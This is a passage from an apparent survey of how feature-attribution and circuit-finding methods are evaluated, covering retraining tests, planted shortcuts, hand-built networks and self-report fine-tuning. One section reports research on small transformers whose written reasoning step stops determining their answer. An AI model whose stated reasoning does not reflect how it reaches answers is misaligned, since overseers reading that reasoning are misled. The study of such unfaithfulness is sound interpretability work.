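| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 |
| Plain gradients | 66.75 |
| Edge detector (ignores the model) | 65.94 |
| Random | 63.53 |
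| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 |

Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. These two methods and the basic gradient method all did worse than random deletion. The two best methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, were applied here to plain gradients. Both add noise to 15 copies of the image and compute a gradient for each copy. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

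Later work gives reasons to doubt two conclusions that these results suggest. The first is that picking pixels at random works better than using Integrated Gradients, and the second is that the two noise-based methods are excellent.

### Features that stand in for one another

Suppose the lender's classifier uses income, and an attribution method correctly identifies this. The tester deletes income from all 1,000 records and retrains the classifier. The new classifier uses postcode instead, which sorts the borrowers in exactly the same way, and still classifies about 850 of them correctly. Because accuracy hasn't changed, the test doesn't count the explanation as correct, even though it is.

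Hooker and colleagues knew that redundant features could do this. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, dealt with it by computing a new ranking after every round of retraining. In their example, a film review calls the movie "great" and says the writer really liked it. After the tester masks "great", the retrained model can still rely on "liked", but the new ranking puts "liked" near the top, so the tester masks it next. In the lender's case, postcode would be at the top of the second ranking. With both fields gone, a classifier can do no better than approve everyone. That is the right decision only for the 550 borrowers who repaid, so accuracy drops from 85% to 55%.

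This version, Recursive ROAR, must run its rounds in order because each ranking comes from the previous round's model. With masking levels from 10% to 90% in steps of ten and five random starts, one method on one dataset takes 45 runs. Madsen and colleagues could do this many runs because they used a small recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that only needed fine-tuning.

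In their results on eight text datasets, each method's score depended on the model and the task. They scored a method by how far it pushed accuracy below the random curve, as a percentage of the maximum possible. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Integrated Gradients scored 56.7 for RoBERTa, the best of the methods tested, and −13.9 for the recurrent network, which is worse than random. On a synthetic question-answering task, its score for RoBERTa fell to −27.9. Attention weights, which earlier studies had called unfaithful, were among the best explanations of the recurrent network on most of the datasets.

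Removing features can also leak information about the label. A method that explains the correct label will pick out "bad" in negative reviews, so the tester masks it there, but the word may remain in positive ones. The retrained model can then learn that a visible "bad" means a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

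In images, the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class too. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes two responses. ROAD fills the holes with a noisy blend of neighbouring pixels, which makes their outline harder to detect. Eval-X trains one classifier on randomly masked images and uses it to judge the deletions, instead of retraining for each method. The paper also points out that if either of two pixels is enough to identify the class, accuracy falls only once both are gone, so none of these tests can show whether a method ranked the two in the right order. GOAR's own test shifts the whole image in the direction given by the attribution, then uses an image generator to make it look realistic again before retraining.

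The basic methods may have done poorly in 2018 partly because pixels with negative attribution scores were ranked last. A pixel's score is negative when it counts against the predicted class. Such pixels can matter a lot to the model, but a tester who deletes the highest-scoring pixels first leaves them until last, so the retrained model can still learn from them. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) shows that these pixels may even lie on the object being classified. If a patch of fur raises the model's score for "dog" a little and its scores for other animals a lot, it lowers the probability of "dog" and gets a negative attribution.

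The remedy is to rank features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, deleting 90% of the features in this order left retrained accuracy 6% lower than random deletion did. Hooker and colleagues had already seen a smaller effect when they squared the basic methods' scores, which changes the ranking in the same way. The methods went from worse than random to slightly better than random.

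### A bias towards blurry maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of deleting pixels that involve no explanation at all. One deletes random pixels scattered across the image, and the other deletes a single random rectangle of the same total area. They retrained on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs:

| Share of pixels deleted | Accuracy, scattered pixels (%) | Accuracy, one rectangle (%) |
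|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6 | 65.9 |
| 50% | 71.0 | 28.2 |
| 90% | 62.0 | 5.3 |

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble one another, so a classifier can still work when scattered pixels are missing, but not when a whole object, such as a bird, is removed. An attribution method can therefore get a good ROAR score just by producing smooth maps, which cause pixels to be removed in contiguous patches.

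Song and colleagues tested this by blurring maps produced by existing methods. Blurring doesn't use the classifier, so it can't add information about how the classifier works. Even so, it lowered the average retrained accuracy, which ROAR counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons. Under ROAD the figure was 78 of 81. Some of the differences were small, and Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, showed no clear pattern. But the smoothness of the unblurred maps also correlated closely with the ROAR results, with an R² between 0.82 and 0.95 depending on the dataset and the share of pixels deleted.

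This undermines SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the two methods that did best in 2018. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods' deletions were more spread out. On Birdsnap, another set of bird photographs, the best variants of the two reduced accuracy to 5.2% when 90% of the pixels were removed. Song and colleagues' random rectangle did about as well on CUB-200. The datasets and training procedures differ, so the similar results prove little, but scattered random pixels were too weak a baseline for methods that delete pixels in clumps.

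### A new model in place of the old one

Testers can at least partly account for redundancy and blur. A harder problem is that the retrained model is not the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that if accuracy falls after retraining, the deleted features were very likely also informative to the original model.

Song and colleagues give a minimal case where that inference fails. An image has two pixels, each on or off at random, and its label is the state of the first. Suppose a badly trained model relies on the second pixel. An accurate attribution method picks out the second pixel, the tester deletes it, and the retrained model predicts the label perfectly from the first. Another method always picks out the first pixel, regardless of the model. When the tester deletes that pixel, the retrained model can only guess, so the method that ignores the model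 gets the better score.

The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR have a related problem. Each example had 16 features, and only the first four were informative about the label. They tested the worst ranking they could construct, which put the 12 uninformative features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 were gone, and they concluded that retraining had correctly shown that the ranking was bad.

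But their formula adds the same large random quantity to all 16 features, in different proportions. A linear model can cancel that noise by subtracting some features from others, and the least-squares model they trained would give weight to the 12 signal-free features to do this. The original model therefore did depend on those 12, and its fall in accuracy without retraining was not just an artifact of deleting them. The retrained models did not need them because the remaining four features are enough to cancel the noise. ROAR correctly identified where the signal lay in the data but misidentified which features the original model was using.

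Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their recursive version measures how faithful a method tends to be for an architecture (a network design) on a given task, and cannot evaluate an individual trained model. If the lender's two classifiers shared an architecture and a set of records, the test would give the same result for both. If a method ranked postcode first and income second, accuracy would still end at 55%, whichever of the two the original classifier used.

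Cai and colleagues start from the model under study. They keep the top-ranked features, blank out the rest, and retrain only the model's last layer, which turns its internal features into a choice of class. The earlier layers are unchanged, so the result bears more directly on the original model. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is 100 times faster than full retraining. However, Hooker and colleagues had found that, with full retraining, keeping the top-ranked features was much worse than deleting them for telling explanation methods apart.

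ROAR is still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and ranks a new method first. With that method, accuracy falls to about 30% after half the pixels are deleted. The ranking would be more informative alongside a measure of how smooth each method's maps are, which Song and colleagues recommend reporting.

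On tabular data, ROAR may not separate explanation methods at all. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, ran it with five methods on income and credit card default records. The area under the accuracy curve ranged only from 0.394 to 0.401 on the income data and from 0.374 to 0.383 on the default data. Katakam concludes that the five methods found comparably important features, but the scores would also be similar if the retrained models made up for each deleted column by using a correlated one.

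### Planting words that decide the label

The other approach is to choose in advance what the model will rely on. A shortcut is an easy pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no connection with the task, like the grey patch in Ross's digits. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure for planting shortcuts in text classifiers and checking that the classifiers have learned them.

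1. Choose a rule. In the simplest one, the made-up word "#0" means that the label is 0 and "#1" means that it is 1. Neither word occurs in the original data, so no example contradicts the rule.
2. Copy some real examples, insert the marker words at random places, and set each label according to the markers, whatever the text says. Add these copies to the training data, which grows by 20%. Also build a test set in which every example contains the markers.
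3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Check that the first model gets close to 100% on the marker test set, and that the second does no better than chance.
5. Run each attribution method on the first model and rank the words in each text.
6. Score the method by its precision, the share of top places that go to the markers. If the rule involves two words, this means the top two places.

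They also used two harder rules. In the "token in context" rule, "#0" or "#1" decides the label only if a third special word appears in the same text. In the "ordered pair" rule, both "#0" and "#1" appear, and the earlier one decides the label. To keep the model from relying on a single special word, they inserted one into some ordinary training examples without changing the labels.

Bastings and colleagues applied all three rules to short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They tested BERT, a pretrained language model, and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network. In every case the model trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% of the marker test set right, while the model without the planted rule got 50%. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of at most 0.6 percentage points.

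These are the precision scores on the long film reviews, where the markers would fill only about 1% of the top places by chance:

| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 99 | 87 | 96 | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| Gradient × input | 59 | 35 | 50 | 100 | 35 | 81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 99 | 62 | 61 | 100 | 71 | 79 |
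| LIME | 99 | 77 | 71 | 100 | 66 | 80 |

Gradient length was clearly the best method for BERT, with precision of at least 87% across all nine combinations of dataset and rule. For the LSTM, it usually found only one of the two words in the harder rules. On the toxicity data with the word-in-context rule, a reader would have to go 26 places down the LSTM's ranking, on average, to find both words, compared with two places for BERT.

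Success on the one-word rule poorly predicted success on the harder ones. Multiplying the gradient by the input found the single marker in the LSTM every time, but its precision was only 35% when the rule required a second word alongside the marker.

Small choices within a method mattered about as much as the choice of method. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which has to be reduced to one score. Using the list's length as a vector gave 99% precision for BERT on the one-word rule in long reviews, while averaging its entries gave about 40%, presumably because positive and negative entries cancel. Integrated Gradients compares the real text with a blank one. On the ordered-pair rule in short reviews, BERT's precision was 71% when the blank consisted of mask tokens and 14% when it consisted of padding. A developer therefore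 learns little from reading that Integrated Gradients passed or failed a test without knowing which of these choices were made.

These figures come from a single run with one trained copy of each model, so small differences between them may not appear again if the models are retrained. The large differences repeat across datasets. Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for finding simple word-based shortcuts in BERT but don't extend the advice to other models.

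### The rule in the data and the rule in the model

When an attribution method fails to find a planted rule, either the method misdescribed the model or the model learned something else, in which case the planted rule is the wrong answer key. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) argues in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that this uncertainty affects almost every way of evaluating explanations, including retraining.

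The risk that the answer key doesn't match what the model learned is most serious for benchmarks that take the key from the formula that generated the data. Akhavan Rahnama discusses one in which the points form clusters, and the designers decided which features should count for each cluster. For one cluster, the key treats the horizontal position as irrelevant. But a network trained on these points used the horizontal position to draw the boundary nearest that cluster, so an explanation that correctly reported this would be wrong according to the key.

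Katakam's synthetic tables show how the mismatch can arise even in a careful design. Each table had 20 columns, 14 or 15 of them pure noise, and one measure was how much importance a method gave to those. The trained networks were right on 84% to 92% of the test cases. Katakam excluded the cases they got wrong from the scoring, reasoning that a model may reach a wrong answer by using different features.

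The same network produced the right answers, though, and it had also fitted its training data perfectly, including labels that random noise had pushed away from the formula. It must therefore have learned something beyond the formula, possibly from the noise columns. A method that reports some use of those columns may be correct, but it would score worse on the benchmark. Katakam's own method gave the noise columns the least importance in all three tasks (6.6% in the simplest, against 16.0% for the widely used method SHAP). It works partly by filtering out directions in which the model's gradients are weak on average over the training data. This would suppress meaningless noise, but also any real dependence that shows up in only a few cases.

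Part of the confusion arises because people want different things from an attribution. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, separate explanations that are "true to the model" from those that are "true to the data". If two columns are correlated, a true-to-the-data explanation shares the credit between them, even if the model uses only one. It would give postcode some credit for the decisions of the lender's income classifier. Liu and colleagues recommend true-to-the-model explanations for showing why a model refused a loan, and true-to-the-data explanations for research into causes, such as which genes affect the response to a drug. Their benchmark can compute scores for either kind because they know the full distribution of the synthetic data. It computes them from the trained model's outputs, so the reference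 scores reflect what the model does rather than the formula behind the labels.

Bastings and colleagues' verification step resolves much of the blame problem. Because they insert the markers at random, nothing else in a text predicts its new label, and the 50% score of the model trained without markers confirms this. A model that gets 99.7% right must be using the markers. The markers contradict the original label in about half of the test texts, so the model evidently relies on them over the rest of the text. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results on a test set in which the markers always contradicted the original label. Unlike ROAR, the check applies to the same trained model that the attribution methods have to explain.

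For the one-word rule, this leaves little doubt. The evidence for the two-word rules is weaker because every text in the marker test set contains the complete rule. A model would still score 100% if it looked only at "#0" or "#1" and ignored the companion word, or if it stopped at the first marker without checking for the second. The single markers scattered through the training data make the model less likely to learn these partial rules, but neither check tests whether it did. As in the lender example, the test covers only some of the possible kinds of input.

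When gradient length finds only one of the two words, it may have missed a word that the LSTM uses, or the LSTM may largely ignore that word. On the toxicity data, Integrated Gradients gave the markers 95% of the top places under the same rule, which suggests that the LSTM did use both. But the procedure was meant to avoid checking one attribution method against another. A better check would be to remove one of the two words and see whether the model stops following the rule.

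Madsen and colleagues, who consider this approach the most valid of the alternatives to their own, also caution that a model may behave very differently on texts with a planted shortcut than on texts without one. High precision shows that a method can find "#0" in a review where that marker alone determines the answer. It does not necessarily show that the method can find the relevant words in an ordinary review, where a dozen may each contribute a little.

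### More natural shortcuts

Researchers have tried to make planted rules resemble those that models pick up by accident. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews, so that the word predicted a positive label without any text being inserted. BERT's accuracy on test reviews containing "movie" fell to 47.5%, about chance, although the rule applied to under 3.3% of the examples.

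The fall shows that BERT had learned something from the altered data, but the ground truth is less certain than with artificial markers. BERT could still use the rest of each review, so a particular positive prediction might depend on "movie", on the praise around it, or on both. Idahl and colleagues also warn that a model may not learn a planted rule at all. It may have found an easier rule, or it may be unable to learn the planted one, as when a model that only counts words is given a rule about word order.

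In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built an image benchmark that measures how far a model has adopted a planted shortcut. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. They varied how reliably the shortcut predicted the type of clothing in training. Then they tested each model on images with the shortcut assigned at random, on the clothing alone and on the shortcut alone. The difference between the last two accuracies shows whether the model classifies better from the clothing or from the shortcut, so the ground truth can record partial reliance. The tint is a useful addition because it has no location, so a map of important pixels has no obvious way to represent it.

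Dembinsky and colleagues used the benchmark to study training penalties like Ross's, which push a model's explanations towards the features people want it to use. These penalties raised the share of importance falling on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy with randomly assigned shortcuts, which should rise if the model has stopped using the shortcuts, improved by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on images with everything but the clothing masked out improved this accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The penalties changed the explanations more than the behaviour, which is a good reason to verify a planted rule with altered inputs rather than an attribution map.

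Akhavan Rahnama prefers to avoid the problem by explaining models that are simple enough to read. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, so each feature's contribution to the total is its weight multiplied by its value. Researchers can therefore check an explanation against the model itself, as they can with small neural networks whose weights they set by hand. But attribution methods are meant for models that nobody can read, and a method that is accurate for logistic regression may still fail on those.

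## Small networks whose computation is known by design

A researcher who sets a network's weights by hand, instead of training it, knows what it computes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built networks this way in *AttributionLab* to test feature attribution methods, after finding that designing the data wasn't enough. A network they trained to tell apart two images, each with one object in the centre and another at the edge, scored 100% with the edge objects alone and 50% with the central objects alone, so an answer key that listed both objects would have been wrong.

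### A colour counter with hand-set weights

Their main network receives an image with patches of several colours on a dark grey background and names the colour that covers the most pixels.

1. A detector for each target colour checks every pixel. The detector for orange (red 255, green 127, blue 0) adds 1 for each of the three values that matches, subtracts 2, and replaces any negative result with 0. It therefore outputs 1 for that exact orange and 0 for everything else.
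2. Further layers add up each detector's outputs across the image, which gives a pixel count for each colour.
3. The last step converts the counts into probabilities.

Even the matching in the first step uses only standard network operations. The basic operation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0. For a whole number x, the expression ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)) equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. To check whether x is 127, the network computes this expression for i = 126 and i = 127 and subtracts the second result from the first.

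The correct explanation follows from the design. Each pixel of the winning colour counts for the answer, each pixel of another target colour counts against it, and the background has no effect. Zhang and colleagues also gave the network a flaw to imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar input. Any colour that is neither a target nor the background activates extra channels, which feed into the counting layers through random connections.

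They scored each attribution method by F1, with a pass mark of 0.5:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Failed with a black image as the blank, passed with the true background colour |
| Occlusion (covers patches and measures the change in output) | Same as Integrated Gradients |
| LIME | Failed or passed depending on the program that divided the image into regions |
| DeepSHAP (passes differences in output back through the layers) | Passed at finding relevant pixels, failed at separating those for the answer from those against it |
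| Grad-CAM and two other methods that produce smooth maps | Passed when scored only on pixels that count for the answer |

The first two failures came from using black as the blank image instead of the true background colour. The background had the value 20 in each colour channel and black has 0, a difference people can barely see. But this network had not been built to handle black, so black triggered its built-in flaw. In a second hand-built network, which counted white pixels on a black background, Integrated Gradients was close to perfect on nearly every image. The test is therefore evidence against a common default setting more than against the method itself. However, someone explaining an ordinary photo classifier has no way to look up the right blank image.

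Zhang and colleagues used the same network to check three faithfulness metrics that alter pixels and measure the change in output without retraining. They ranked eight attribution methods by each metric and by accuracy against the network's known computation, then correlated the rankings. For Insertion, which adds pixels to a blank canvas in order of importance, the correlation was 0.02. It rose to 0.42 after they removed the network's flaw, which was its response to unfamiliar input. The correlations for the other two metrics rose from 0.47 to 0.61 and from 0.65 to 0.81. Correlations over eight methods are imprecise, but all three rose. This supports Hooker and colleagues' objection to deleting pixels without retraining, because the researchers could remove the response to unfamiliar input separately.

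### A program compiled into a transformer

The answer key for the colour counter lists the inputs that matter. Other explanations describe the steps inside a network, and checking them requires a key to those steps. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) provides one by compiling a short program, whose steps are known, into the weights of a transformer, the network design behind current language models.

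A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in a text. Attention layers move information between positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. Every layer adds its results to these lists, which later layers use as input.

One of Lindner and colleagues' programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It has three lines:

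1. Mark each position 1 if its letter is "x" and 0 if not.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

The first line looks at one position at a time, so the compiler turns it into an MLP. The second and third lines combine information from several positions, so together they become an attention layer. Because this kind of transformer has to start with attention and end with an MLP, the compiler adds one of each that does nothing. The list at each position has 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, and the other two hold the mark and the fraction. For the input "x a c x", the layers write the following:

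| Layer | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | – | – | – | – |
| First MLP (the mark) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second attention layer (the fraction) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second MLP | – | – | – | – |

A tool meant to find where this network recognises an "x" should identify the first MLP. An answer key like this can also reveal steps that never affect the output, such as the postcode lookup in the lender's third classifier.

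Compiled networks are limited as test cases because they look very little like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has its own reserved place in the network's internal list of numbers, so a tool could do well just by reading those places one at a time. Trained networks, by contrast, seem to store many features in overlapping combinations of numbers, which researchers call superposition. Compiled programs also can't express much of what language models do, such as making one next word somewhat more likely than another.

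Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more natural by training a compressed version. For the letter counter, they cut the 14 numbers to six without hurting its performance. A compressed sorting network also got almost every answer right, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as the original's (the average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a match). The original recorded where each item should go by switching on one of several slots, while the compressed network seems to have used the size of a single number. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly, even though training had changed only the compression, not the compiled layers.

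### Natural-looking weights around a fixed circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained new transformers from scratch while forcing them to keep a chosen circuit, meaning the components and connections that carry out a task. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the new network, leaving some components unassigned. Training then rewarded three things:

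1. The network gives the right answers.
2. It responds correctly to swaps. The researchers run it on two inputs and copy an assigned component's activity from the second run into the first. The output must match what the program would produce if someone swapped the corresponding variable.
3. Swapping the activity of an unassigned component leaves the output unchanged.

Suppose the first input to the letter counter is "x a c x" and the second is "a x x a". Swapping the marks replaces 1, 0, 0, 1 with 0, 1, 1, 0, so the program would output 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The network must output the same fractions, even though its input is still "x a c x". If the researchers swap an unassigned attention component instead, the network must still output 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

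An earlier method, interchange intervention training, used only the first two rewards. Gupta and colleagues found that unassigned components did part of the computation in networks trained this way, so the supposed circuit was an incomplete answer key. Adding the third reward largely stopped this.

The collection has 86 networks. Compiled programs supplied the circuits for 85 of them. The other performs a task well known in this field, identifying who receives something. If a sentence has Mary and John visiting a shop and John handing over an apple, the network should name Mary as the recipient. Training a network usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU. Compared with compiled networks, the trained networks had weights distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network, and a circuit-finding tool behaved on them more as it does on an ordinary one.

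The circuits in Gupta and colleagues' networks are slightly less certain than those a compiler produces. When they replaced the activity of components outside the circuit with its average, the output stayed the same, as it should if the circuits are correct. When they set the activity to zero instead, some of those components did affect the output. They accept that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test.

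They ran five circuit-finding methods on their 16 main networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns which components it can switch off. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, did poorly in its basic form. A version that averages gradients over several points did not differ significantly from ACDC, but 16 networks are too few to establish that the two are equally good.

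The networks, as well as the methods, may have contributed to the poor results. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until they passed every swap test. Such small gradients could handicap gradient-based methods in a way that ordinary networks would not.

### The same methods on ordinary models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) scored circuit-finding methods on both kinds of network in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They used one small transformer that they trained to have a known circuit for the "Mary and John" task, following Gupta and colleagues' approach, and four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

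With the known circuit, they could measure how often a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. A perfect score is 1, and guessing should score about 0.5. The ordinary models have no known circuit, so they measured how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. They replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its activity on a different input, then compared the remaining preference for the right answer with the full model's. They repeated this for circuits of many sizes. A score of 0 means no difference from the full model.

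| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching, average activity | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

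The two kinds of score often disagree, although the fourth of these methods did well in every column. Exact edge patching measures the effect of changing each connection, while attribution patching only estimates it. Exact edge patching had the best score on GPT-2 but did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it considers each connection alone, which can miss the effect of changing several together.

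It's hard to know which column to believe. The first comes from a single artificial network, and the others measure something weaker than finding the mechanism, because different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, just as income and postcode both reproduce the lender's decisions.

A later competition added more results of the weaker kind. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new circuit-finding methods from three teams, several of which matched or beat earlier methods on ordinary models. The published results include no score for the new methods on the known circuit, so it is unclear whether they are better at locating mechanisms or only at choosing connections that reproduce the output.

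The second half of MIB tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular quantity. One hypothesis was that models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so there is a one to carry. In 30 + 47, there isn't. If a method has found where the model stores the carry, copying the activity there from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The most successful method, which learns where to look by training on such swaps, got the predicted answer 65% of the time in the best layer of Llama 3.1. On Google's Gemma 2, results were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues didn't know how these models add, as they would with a network compiled to do it, so they couldn't tell whether the methods had missed the carry or the models don't use one.

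### When a written step stops mattering

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) let small transformers learn freely, but chose a task where the answer can be calculated from only two places, a written step or the original question. The task was arithmetic such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, where 18 − 19 is the written step. (The numbers wrap round at 97, so −1 becomes 96.)

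The researchers added errors to the training data. In some examples they replaced a number in the question with a random one, and in some they replaced the result of the multiplication, here the 18, but they never changed the final answer. If 1% of questions and 10% of steps contain an error, a network that relies on the step can be right about 90% of the time, and one that relies on the question about 99%.

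To find out which one a network uses, they let it write its step, replaced the 18 with a random number, and checked whether its preferred answer changed. The interventional non-flip rate is the share of answers that stay the same. A rate near 0 means the network calculates from the written step, and a rate near 1 means it ignores the step. The test resembles Lanham and colleagues' test of inserting mistakes, in a setting simple enough that the results have few other interpretations.

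With error-free training data, the rate was 0, although skipping the step would have fitted the data equally well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since the step needs one operation and the question needs two. When they made the question harder to solve in one go, it took more errors in the steps before networks began to skip them.

There is no single level of noise at which skipping begins. For each error rate in the questions, the non-flip rate stayed near 0 up to some error rate in the steps and then climbed steeply. Three of their settings show the pattern:

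| Errors in questions | Errors in steps | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | Uses the written step |
| 10% | 10% | Uses both, and is close to guessing when they conflict |
| 1% | 10% | Skips the written step |

The network in the last row showed all three kinds of behaviour during training: it used its steps early on, then passed through the mixed stage, and finally skipped them as its accuracy rose from about 90% to 99%. Longer training made the network more accurate but its written reasoning less faithful. The timing varied between random seeds, and sometimes the final behaviour did too.

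A network that uses its intermediate step to get the answer and one that doesn't can both write 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, so the text alone doesn't distinguish them.

The percentages are unlikely to carry over to deployed models. These networks had three layers in most experiments, wrote one step and were trained only to predict the next symbol. Current reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers. Wang and colleagues did not study that kind of training.

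### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

Researchers know more about the computation in these networks than in any others in this field, but these networks are also the least like the ones people want explained. The letter counter keeps 14 numbers per position and performs one task. Even Gupta and colleagues' more natural networks perform only one task each, while a language model has to handle many tasks, from arithmetic to casual conversation.

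The usual defence of testing on these networks is that failing an easy case can still disqualify a method. For example, a method that can't find a three-line program in a tiny transformer shouldn't be trusted on Llama. Zhang and colleagues formalise this by defining "works on a class of networks" as scoring above some threshold on every network in the class. One score below the threshold therefore refutes the claim that a method works on the class, while passing on one network leaves all the others untested. Lindner and colleagues similarly describe success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar".

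Failing an easy test can be stronger evidence about an explanation method than passing it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all explanation methods are reliable on large models, and that 95% of the reliable ones and 60% of the unreliable ones pass the test. A method that passes then has a 61% chance of being reliable, up from 50%, and one that fails has an 11% chance.

That calculation assumes that reliable methods rarely fail on artificial networks, which requires these networks to be easy for them. But artificial networks can be difficult in their own ways, such as InterpBench's tiny gradients or the colour counter's built-in reaction to black. Lindner and colleagues also point out that a method might depend on features that only real models have. If these problems made 20% of reliable methods fail, a method that failed would have a 33% chance of being reliable. The defence is therefore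 strongest when researchers can trace a failure to the method itself, as Zhang and colleagues could with DeepSHAP, which found the right pixels but confused evidence for the answer with evidence against it.

When a method fails on a network whose computation is known by design, its supporters can still make the narrower claim that it works on ordinarily trained models. For exact edge patching, they could cite its excellent score on GPT-2. But that score measures only how well a circuit reproduces GPT-2's behaviour, and nobody knows GPT-2's true circuit to compare it with.

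Researchers can't use these networks to test self-explanations, because the networks can't explain their answers in words. Such tests need a model that can already produce language, and researchers can't set the weights of such a model by hand.

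## Language models fine-tuned to hold known preferences

Researchers can fine-tune a working language model to follow a rule they have picked. If the training examples show what to choose without stating the rule, the researchers can then ask the model what rule it follows and compare its answer with the rule they picked.

### Where the idea came from

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to have broad tendencies. One of these models, fine-tuned to make risky decisions, described its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries as "Risk-seeking", although nobody had trained it to describe itself (example given in Lindsey, 2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*).

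This effect takes very little retraining to produce. Researchers often fine-tune with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that they train while the original model stays fixed. An adapter's size depends on a setting called its rank, and *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a single adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, was enough to produce the effect.

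If a model can only answer "risk-seeking" or "risk-averse", a random guess is right half the time, and a correct answer doesn't show whether the model can report how much risk it takes.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models to predict their own outputs. It needed no planted rule, because anyone can check such a prediction by running the model. For example, a model that would continue the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should answer "u" when asked for the second character of its response. The models had to answer without a chain of thought.

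After fine-tuning on 30,000 questions of this type, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time on new datasets. GPT-4o, fine-tuned on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, with 49.4% correct against Llama's 36.6%. Each model therefore had some information about itself that the other did not learn from the examples.

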